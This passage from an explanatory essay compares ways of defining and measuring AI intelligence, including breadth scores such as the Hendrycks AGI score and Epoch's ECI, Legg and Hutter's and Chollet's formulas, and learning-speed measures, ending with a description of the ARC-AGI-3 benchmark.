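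Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads Safe Superintelligence, described something close to SAI three months before the paper. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagined a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who doesn't know very much yet. Patel contrasted this with the Charter's idea of AGI, and Sutskever agreed when Patel described his goal as a mind that can learn to do every job.

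Rafael Rafailov of Thinking Machines, another AI company, predicted in October 2025 that the first superintelligence would be a superhuman learner. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), ended his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* by calling for agents that can make discoveries as people do, instead of containing what people have discovered. He too spoke to Patel in 2025, and criticized language models for not learning from their own experience.

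These proposals do not all measure the same thing. Sutskever and Sutton stress learning that continues while a system is in use. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, cares more about how little data a system needs. He told Musser in the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would have "read far less than us" and would still learn and reason much better.

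### Declaring AGI in late 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman said the term no longer had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

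The episode supports the complaint that people use the term AGI in ways nobody can assess. The Charter's criterion of economically valuable work can be measured at least roughly, but a spiritual concept has no metric.

Other definitions imply other dates for AGI's arrival. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists one that requires an AI to outdo the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, and a proposal by the AI critic Gary Marcus that requires success at three of five tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality as separate from level of intelligence. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but barely articulate.

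Hassabis, by contrast, said at Google's I/O conference in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. His colleague Oriol Vinyals said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still could not learn from experience.

In November the debate turned to superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* recounts that Elon Musk responded with a post about entering the singularity. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny kind of superintelligence),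 according to Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026).

LeCun's reply works against anyone who thinks superintelligence means being better at everything. But he judges Claude by a skill it lacks, and his own paper rejects that kind of checklist. By the standard of SAI, he should have asked how long Claude would take to learn to drive better than people do. Zoom Tech also reports him saying that current systems cannot do some physical tasks that children learn naturally, which is closer to that standard.

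## How speed of learning differs from breadth of ability

Breadth of ability is how many tasks a system already does well. SAI would instead rank systems by how quickly they learn new ones. If broader systems always learned faster, the two rankings would agree and the choice between them would hardly matter.

### How a breadth score is built

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI with a score from 0% to 100%. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to correlate. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and divided those points among narrower tests. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

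| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These numbers are now out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, although several much stronger ones had come out.

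Very little of the total score measures learning. The "speed" row covers abilities such as reaction time, reading and simple arithmetic. Memory storage is closer, since it tests whether a system can still recall a name or follow a procedure it met the day before. A one-point item called "adaptation" is also closer. It is a card-sorting game in which the player has to work out an unstated rule from feedback on each move. Memory storage and adaptation are worth 11 points together, so a system that retained nothing overnight and could not learn from feedback could still score 89%. GPT-5 got none of those 11 points, though it got two of the four points for induction, which also involves finding a hidden rule.

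Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Others object to the averaging itself. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system scoring 90% on processing speed gets nine points even if it cannot retain anything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that penalize weak areas. In working memory, for example, GPT-5 got 100% for text, 50% for combining senses, 25% for images and 0% for sound. The ordinary average is about 44%, but the paper reports a geometric mean (the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together) of 1.9%. A strict geometric mean would be zero, so the paper apparently replaces the zero with a tiny number. Across all ten abilities, its combined measure gives GPT-5 about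 24%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A more current composite is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many existing benchmarks. Nobody sets its weights by hand. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope k. The expected score of a model on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

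1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the benchmark's slope is steep, a slightly more capable model will score much higher. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the available scores, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as each has scores on at least four. The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

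In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's ECI, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software was below Fable 5.1's 167. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Epoch had just switched the index to a Bayesian model, which could account for some of that rise (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

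The index reflects learning only as far as its benchmarks do. It also favors generalists. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. AlphaFold would presumably get no score, since it could not take four of the tests.

### Buying skill

A high breadth score does not necessarily show that an AI system can learn, because, as Chollet argues, developers can raise a system's skill with extra training data or built-in knowledge.

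In the extreme case, a lookup table that stores the answers to a benchmark's 10,000 published questions will get full marks but be unable to answer a new question. Real systems have only milder forms of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar or identical to the tests, and advise testers to rephrase the questions. Epoch AI warns that its index can overestimate models whose developers optimized for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more.

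Rephrasing the questions catches memorized answers, but Chollet's argument also applies when nobody has cheated. Suppose two students learn the material and get the same exam mark, one after a week of study and the other after a year. A teacher would expect the first to do better in a new course, but couldn't identify that student from the mark alone.

Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning about new problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel connect this distinction to Chollet's view and argue that any way of weighing one against the other is arbitrary. Their own definition of intelligence covers both, since a system can succeed at a type of task even if it fails on the first try. If they are right, replacing breadth with speed of learning would mean choosing to measure a different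 part of intelligence, rather than correcting a mistaken measurement.

### Two systems and a new task

Suppose that system G averages 90 on a set of 100 tasks and system S averages 60, so G scores much higher on breadth. Both systems then start a new task with a score of 20. G gains 5 points for every 1,000 examples, while S gains 60 points from its first 100. To reach 80, G needs 12,000 examples and S needs 100.

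If an expert charges $2 to label each example, teaching the task costs $24,000 for G and $200 for S. If a simulator produces a million free examples an hour, both systems will have enough within a minute, and the difference hardly matters unless processing the examples takes a lot of computation.

S could also catch up on the old tasks. If it kept gaining 0.6 points per example, it would need 50 examples to go from 60 to 90 on a typical task, or 5,000 for all 100 tasks. That is less than half of what G needs for the one new task. This optimistically assumes that S's progress does not slow down as it gets better and that it forgets nothing.

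The example's most questionable assumption is that both systems start at 20. G has learned a hundred tasks well, and some of that knowledge would probably help with the next one. If G started at 75, it would need only 1,000 examples. But to match S, it would have to start at 79.5, where it could almost do the task already. So G can make up for slow learning with broad knowledge, but only on tasks close to what it knows.

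### The case for breadth

The best argument for breadth is that existing knowledge often gives a head start on a new task, as when a language model that already knows some optics has to learn to use a new spectrometer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* accepts part of this argument. It says that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share structure, but warns that the tasks can also interfere with one another. Goldfeder and colleagues reject breadth of ability as the goal, but they still need breadth of knowledge as a means, because their own plan starts from generic knowledge.

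Many users also need a system that works on the first day. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video editing, to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. A client who wants one drawing does not have a hundred finished drawings to teach S with, so its ability to learn quickly is of little use to her.

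A high breadth score does not guarantee that a system will be useful on its first day in a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

A third argument is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the computing power used to train them. Learning may improve along with these capabilities, in which case a breadth score would be an easy substitute for measuring it.

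This is possible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. More computing power usually means more training data, which Chollet says can raise skill. Scores would rise together even if the extra training did nothing for learning. As a small example, the total in the table more than doubled from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while memory storage and the card-sorting item both stayed at zero.

GPT-6 Astra is an example on the other side, since its breadth and its learning seem to have improved together. It scored four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) also found it ahead of Sol on long knowledge-work projects and on business workflows. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation credits Astra with a real advance in learning. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar environments,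 and Kamradt found Astra both better at solving them and more efficient at learning how. (Its score there depended heavily on the software around the model, at 62.7% in one arrangement and 99.9% in another, as EconoTimes (2026) reported.)

One such case cannot settle the question. A proper test would take several dozen models with known breadth scores and give them tasks invented after their training ended. It would record each model's initial performance and how many examples the model needed to reach a fixed level. If the broader models started higher but improved no faster, breadth would predict initial performance but not speed of learning.

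### Strange intelligence

Astra leads in mathematics and comes second in software, a mild case of what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "jagged" profile. Jaggedness persists in newer models. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more general term, "strange intelligence". They call an intelligence strange to the extent that it differs from the typical human kind, which they call familiar. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one area and worse than a child in another, and it can combine brilliant work with absurd mistakes in the same area. They expect AI to stay strange because its architecture and training are so unlike human biology and evolution.

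Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image recognition as an example. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly will now get it wrong. A 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. This finding counts against critics who took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They conclude that neither a single bizarre failure nor a single impressive result, such as a high IQ score, is good evidence of a system's overall ability. IQ tests may track wider abilities in people, but the same relationship need not hold for AI systems.

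Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this argument about ability, but it probably applies to learning too. Humans learn at very uneven speeds: they acquire language easily, Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, but find logical reasoning about abstract propositions hard. In the SAI paper, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its problem well. This also suggests that learning speed is uneven, since a learner should be faster on tasks that fit its prior. A language model might pick up a new programming language from a short manual but need an enormous amount of practice to fold a shirt.

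If so, a single figure for speed of learning has the same problem as a single figure for breadth. Suppose system A needs 10 examples to learn one task and 10,000 to learn another, while system B needs 1,000 for each. By the ordinary average, A needs 5,005 examples per task and B needs 1,000, so B learns about five times as fast. By the geometric mean, A needs only about 316, so A learns about three times as fast as B. Both averages are valid, and the ordinary one is right for a laboratory that pays for every example and needs both tasks equally often.

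## How to measure speed of learning, and on which tasks

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* names speed as its metric but gives no formula for it. To measure it, a tester must first choose which tasks the system must learn, what it may know at the start, what level it must reach, which resource to count as it learns, and how to combine results across tasks. For the spectrometer, the task might be to identify fifty unlabelled samples, starting from general knowledge of optics but no manual. The target might be 95% correct, and the tester might count the samples the system uses up in practice.

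Two older definitions of intelligence come with formulas, and each formula makes some of these choices.

### Legg and Hutter's sum

Legg and Hutter describe an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent answers with an action. The agent doesn't know the environment in advance, so it has to find out what brings reward. Their measure is

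Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit.
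- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 30-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 40-bit program. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Simplicity is a poor guide to a task's importance, even if it is useful for defining intelligence. Chess gets a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program, and running a spectrometer would get a far smaller one.

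The sum also measures performance rather than speed. Learning quickly raises V only if some of the reward is available early. Suppose an environment rewards the right action with 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that takes ten cycles to find the right action can collect only 1/1,024 of the total. But if the environment gives all its reward in cycle 1,000, an agent that learns in ten cycles and one that needs 900 get the same score. An agent that knew the right action from the start gets the maximum score in both environments without learning anything. The measure does test how quickly an agent learns from past data, as Legg and Hutter say, but the score also depends on what the agent already knew and how good it eventually becomes.

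They deliberately left out how much computation a system uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Ignoring computation is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but less useful for SAI, since Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that learn under realistic limits on resources.

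### Chollet's ratio

Chollet compares what a system learns to do with how much information it needed to learn it. His formula measures information by program length. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. Sol is the shortest program that does a task at the required level. The formula uses three quantities, each a fraction of H(Sol).

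The first is priors, P, the part of the solution that the system already contains before training:

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | system at the start)) / H(Sol)

Experience, E, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, summed over the training steps. Repeating material the system has already learned doesn't count. If a fast learner absorbs everything in the first 10 steps of a 100-step course, only those 10 steps count as its experience, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needed them.

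The third quantity is generalization difficulty, GD, which measures how far the task goes beyond its training examples. In Chollet's illustration, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer rule that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would get it right. GD is the part of the solution still missing when a program has both the starting system and the shortest rule that was perfect in training:

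GD = H(Sol | shortest perfect training rule, system at the start) / H(Sol)

The intelligence of the system is then

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

θ is the target level of skill and ω is the value of reaching it. C is a curriculum, a course of training that gets the system to the target, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. Courses that end below the target add nothing to the sum, so a system that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the score.

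Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. System M already contains 600 of those bits, gets 200 from training and faces a gap of 200 bits between its training and the real task. System N contains 100, gets 400 from training and faces a gap of 500. M's ratio is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25, while N's is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. N scores four times as high although it needed twice as much information from training.

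Speed alone would rank M above N. A laboratory that wants its spectrometer working soon should choose M, but a researcher comparing learning methods should be more interested in N. In the extreme case, a system with the skill already built in has a generalization difficulty (GD) near zero and therefore almost no intelligence by Chollet's formula, however useful it is.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the whole intuitive notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, though it accepts that efficiency is a manifestation of it. That matters little for SAI, which could be a good goal whether or not people call the quantity intelligence. A bigger problem is that no program can compute H in general. Chollet therefore recommends a simpler comparison in practice, which is to give systems with similar prior knowledge the same tasks, set a level that all of them can reach,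 and see which needs the least experience.

Teaching also affects the result. Chollet notes that the same system learns more efficiently with a better curriculum. Testers could give every system the same lessons, but that favours the systems those lessons happen to suit. They could instead let each developer design the lessons, but then the test partly measures how well the developers teach.

### Learning curves

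A learning curve plots a system's performance against the resources it has used so far, such as attempts or hours. Three common measures reduce the curve to a single number. Time to threshold is the amount used before the system first reaches a chosen level of performance. The area under the curve is its total performance over a fixed period. Regret is how far that total falls short of the best possible total.

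Legg and Hutter give an example with two agents. One quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles, averaging a reward of 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every cycle.

| Measure | Quick agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles to reach 0.9 | almost none | 80 |
| Cycles to reach 0.95 | never does | 80 |
| Area after 100 cycles | 90 | 36 |
| Area after 1,000 cycles | 900 | 936 |
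| Regret after 100 cycles | 10 | 64 |
| Regret after 1,000 cycles | 100 | 64 |

The exploring agent catches up after 640 cycles, so the better choice depends on how long the job will last. Area and regret always rank agents the same way over the same period, but regret also shows that the exploring agent has stopped losing anything, while the quick agent still loses 0.1 per cycle. To calculate regret, however, a tester has to know the best possible performance, which is often unknown for a new task.

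Time to threshold doesn't count mistakes made during learning. This is fine for a system that practises in a simulator, but regret is a better measure for one that learns on real patients.

A system can also cross a threshold by luck, so short tests are likely to overstate how fast it learns. Suppose it gets 70% of readings right on average and the target is 80%. In a test of ten readings, it has a 38% chance of passing by getting at least eight right. If testers repeat the test after each of five practice sessions, it has a 91% chance of passing at least once, even if it learns nothing from the practice. With 100 readings in a test, the chance of passing any one test falls to about 2%.

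### Attempts, money or hours

Suppose system A reaches a score of 80 after 100 attempts, which cost $1 each and take 50 hours in total. System B needs 1,000 attempts to reach 80, but they cost $0.05 each and take 2 hours in total. With more practice, A levels off at 85 and B reaches 95.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to reach 80 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Money to reach 80 | $100 | $50 |
| Time to reach 80 | 50 hours | 2 hours |
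| Highest score | 85 | 95 |

A learns ten times as fast as B when speed is measured in attempts, but B learns 25 times as fast as A when it is measured in hours, and B costs half as much. If the target is 90, only B can reach it, so these comparisons don't matter.

Converting everything to money sometimes settles the comparison. If each attempt also uses up a chemical sample, B needs 900 more samples than A and saves only $50, so A is cheaper whenever a sample costs more than about 6 cents. If an hour of waiting also costs the laboratory $10, B saves another $480, and A is cheaper only when a sample costs more than about 59 cents.

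Of the three units, hours are probably the easiest to manipulate. If B can practise on several computers at once, its developers can halve its learning time by renting twice as many, even though it needs just as much practice. Chollet's example of the opposite extreme in number of attempts is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2. That is possible only if many games run at once. OpenAI Five beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found strategies that reliably beat it.

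Chollet also lists computation, energy and risk as possible units. Risk is hard to measure, and reducing it can conflict with speed, since trying unfamiliar things may teach a system faster but also be more dangerous. Computation used to learn a skill should be counted separately from computation used to perform it. A system that learns to use the spectrometer with little computation but needs a lot for each reading may use more in total within a year than one that learned slowly.

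### The teenager who learns to drive

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while AI systems need far more. The gap was large in 2019. Chollet cited a finding from that period that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a deep learning model to drive from labelled examples.

But the teenager has already spent about seventeen years seeing, moving, judging distances and riding in other people's cars. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* ("LeCun: AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence," 2026) reports LeCun's estimate of how much data a child takes in through sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in roughly 115 terabytes of visual data. A typical large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens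 (fragments of text) of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun treats the two amounts as about equal.

He uses the comparison to argue that AI needs to learn from more than text. It also weakens his driving example, because a seventeen-year-old has had nearly all of her visual experience before her first lesson. At the same rate, she has taken in about 490 terabytes through her eyes, and twenty hours of driving lessons would add 0.14 terabytes, or about 0.03%.

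Bytes are a crude measure, though. Most of what a child sees in one second is almost the same as in the second before, and Chollet's formula counts only information that is both new and relevant. A short driving manual teaches more about driving than a year of looking at a bedroom ceiling. So LeCun's figures don't show that a child and a language model have had equal amounts of experience. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models, but this comparison has the same problem. The baby's advantage is probably enormous if only words count, but less clear if everything the baby sees while hearing them counts as well.

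Whether to count earlier learning depends on the purpose of the measurement. A company choosing a driver for next month should measure both the teenager and the model from the first lesson, because it doesn't have to pay for the teenager's childhood or the model's pretraining (the general training a model gets before anyone gives it a particular task). But someone who wants to know whether people learn more efficiently than machines has to count the teenager's seventeen years and the trillions of words in the model's pretraining.

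Counting all of the earlier learning toward one task would be just as wrong. The teenager's years of seeing also helped her to read, cook and catch a ball, and pretraining likewise helps with many tasks. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and lets a model learn each new task for $10, while a system without pretraining needs $1,000 per task. Pretraining pays for itself after about 101,000 tasks. A fair estimate of the cost of learning one task therefore depends on how many other tasks the same pretraining will help with, which developers may not know when they publish a result.

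Chollet proposes choosing tasks for which earlier learning hardly matters. A fair test should assume only what people probably know from birth: that objects hold together and persist, that some things act with goals, how to compare and add small numbers, and some basic geometry. By this standard, driving is a bad test because it depends on road signs, language and familiarity with traffic. An invented vehicle with unfamiliar controls would be somewhat better.

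Chollet would not subtract the ways of learning that people are born with, such as an expectation that events have causes, because these priors are part of the ability the test should measure. He admits that the line between such strategies and ordinary knowledge is partly subjective. It seems even harder to draw for pretraining, which gives a language model facts about roads and also makes it better at learning from a few examples. Subtracting everything from pretraining would remove much of the ability to learn, but developers could give their systems a head start if nothing were subtracted. Publishing a system's score before its first lesson, along with the whole learning curve, would at least show how large that head start was.

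### Which tasks count, and how much

Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of importance open. Chollet's formula includes a weight for it, ω, but no rule for setting that weight, and he calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". The weights could plausibly come from at least three sources.

Economic value has the advantage that wages and prices already exist, so testers could weight each task by what people spend on it in a year. But prices depend on what buyers can afford, so a cure for baldness may count for more than a cure for a disease of the very poor. Unpaid work, such as caring for a parent at home, counts for nothing. AI also changes prices. If systems learn to translate well, translation becomes cheap, and the task may lose weight just because a machine has mastered it. Testers can avoid this last problem by fixing the prices before the test.

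A survey or vote could give proper weight to unpaid care. It would work less well for technical tasks that most voters have never heard of. In 1990, for example, few people would have thought of predicting the shapes of proteins. A simple vote might also give too little weight to a task that matters a great deal to a small group, such as translating a language with five thousand speakers.

Scientific need would have worked better as a weight for proteins. Researchers could weight each task by how much other work is waiting for it. However, this method covers only research, each field will tend to favour its own problems, and it is hard to predict which results will be useful. It still seems the best of the three methods for useful tasks that no human can do, since these often have neither a market nor a public following. For ordinary work, prices corrected by a survey would probably be more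 sensible. Combining the two lists would require another weight.

The weights given to tasks can change which system ranks first. For example, system X might learn task P in 1 hour and task Q in 6, while system Y takes 4 hours for P and 2 for Q.

| Weight of P | Weight of Q | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.0 hours | 2.4 hours |

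X is faster when P has more than 4/7 of the weight, about 57%, and Y is faster when P has less. If P is high-frequency trading and Q is running a spectrometer, a market-based list could favour X and a list made by chemists could favour Y. SAI's supporters therefore need to choose the weights before they can say which of two such systems is closer to the goal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect this disagreement, since they reject linear models of intelligence altogether. It disappears only when one system is faster at every task.

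Even when testers agree on the weights, the ranking can depend on whether they average times or speeds. With equal weights, Y has the lower average time, but X has the higher average speed, at about 0.58 tasks per hour against 0.375. Averaging speeds gives more weight to the tasks a system learns quickly, while averaging times gives more weight to those it learns slowly. The choice matters more when a system fails to learn a task. If X never learns Q, its average time is infinite, but its average speed only drops to 0.5, which is still higher than Y's. Neither result seems right, so a tester could instead set a deadline and report the share of tasks learned by then, along with the time taken to learn them.

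### Tasks no person can do

The definition of SAI uses human performance as the target for human tasks. For useful tasks outside the human domain, it requires only that the system can "adapt to" them and sets no performance level.

Human performance can be a poor target even for tasks that people can attempt. Chollet describes a puzzle of finding a route through a set of points. People are very good at finding a short route when there are few points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible algorithms. A system could exceed humans at finding the longest route and still be bad at it.

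The most practical alternative is the level that users need. Biologists can say how accurate a predicted protein shape must be to help them design a drug, and laboratories can measure real shapes to check the predictions. Where nobody knows what level would be useful, testers could compare a new system with the best existing software, though this target rises whenever the software improves. For high-speed echolocation, bats provide a natural standard.

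These options set a target level but not a standard for speed, because nobody has ever learned the task unaided. The best standard may be the time a team of engineers would take to write a program that reaches the same level. People can't predict how proteins fold without tools, for example, but they did eventually build AlphaFold. If a system learned in a week to predict the behaviour of a new class of materials, and a good team would need two years to build software that does the same, the system would be superhuman in a clear sense. Running the comparison would be expensive, and estimates of how long a team would need are often wrong.

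### Counting the settings people choose

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk's book, turns its count of the settings that people choose by hand into a rival measure that leaves time out. Its adaptivity index is

α = (1 − h / h_max) · ρ

Here h is the average number of settings a person must choose for a new task, h_max is the number needed for a specialist tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance divided by the specialist's. A system that needs 5 settings instead of 50 and performs 95% as well as the specialist scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A system that needs 20 settings and performs just as well as the specialist scores 0.6.

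Kriuk counts settings rather than hours of human work because hours depend on who does the work. An expert may take a minute to make a choice that would take a beginner weeks. Kriuk also counts default values and the wording of prompts. If a system has 50 settings and 48 are defaults from a software library, people still chose all 50, even if the current user never looked at the defaults. This method captures much of the hidden human work, but it is a poor measure of how long that work took. Accepting 48 defaults may take no time, while choosing one difficult setting may take a month.

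The index also does not measure how much a system has to practise. A system with no settings would get a perfect score even if it took ten years to match the specialist. Kriuk does consider data elsewhere in the book, and prefers a system that needs many examples and no human decisions to one that needs few examples and many decisions. A laboratory with only six samples would prefer the second system, because it has too few examples for the first.

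A second version of the index scores each setting from 0 to 1 by how far the system chooses it by itself, then takes a weighted average. This version is easier to inflate. Suppose a system has 10 equally weighted settings and chooses 5 of them, scoring 0.5. If its developers add 10 trivial settings that it also chooses, with the same weight, it scores 0.75, though a person still has to choose the same 5. Giving trivial settings almost no weight would prevent this, but someone has to pick the weights, and Kriuk concedes that there is no principled way to avoid that decision.

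Kriuk deals more directly than Goldfeder and colleagues with work done before the task arrives. His fuller measure is the weighted number of settings in the system plus λ times the number in the process that produced it, and a lower score is better. Suppose one system needs 5 settings from its user and 200 from its designers, while another needs 30 and 50. If λ is 0, design work isn't counted, and the first system does better, with a score of 5 against 30. If λ is 1, the second does better, with 80 against 205. The two are equal when λ is 1/6. Kriuk suggests a value near 0 for a system built for a single use, and around 1 or higher for one that many people will use in different settings. He counts design work more heavily in shared systems because every user inherits the designers' choices, and the measure is about dependence on people. A measure of resources used per user would count it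 less, since shared design work, like pretraining, is spread over many users.

The book also has a useful idea about when to start timing. In most tests of learning, the system is told that it has a new task. Kriuk would also measure how often a system notices an unannounced change, how soon it responds, and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose a technician replaces the spectrometer's lamp without telling anyone, and the system takes a day to notice and an hour to relearn its settings. Its learning time might be recorded as one hour, even though the laboratory would have had bad readings for 25 hours.

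## ARC-AGI-3: a test that scores learning against people

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games used to measure how many moves a player needs to learn and finish a game it has never seen. It settles most of the choices that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* left open. The tasks are invented games, the target is to finish every level, and the resource measured is moves. Players are compared with members of the public who played each game for the first time.

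François Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026 and described it in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It is the third in a series that began in 2019 with ARC-AGI-1, which came out alongside Chollet's definition of intelligence. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per puzzle.

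The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the leading models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize believes that training on similar puzzles explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones, which leaves little to learn during the test. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, which is the color code ARC puzzles use, although the prompt didn't mention it.

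### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to find its way through a kind of maze and work out how to deal with guards and moving patrols.

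Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only the basic knowledge that Chollet thinks a fair test can assume.

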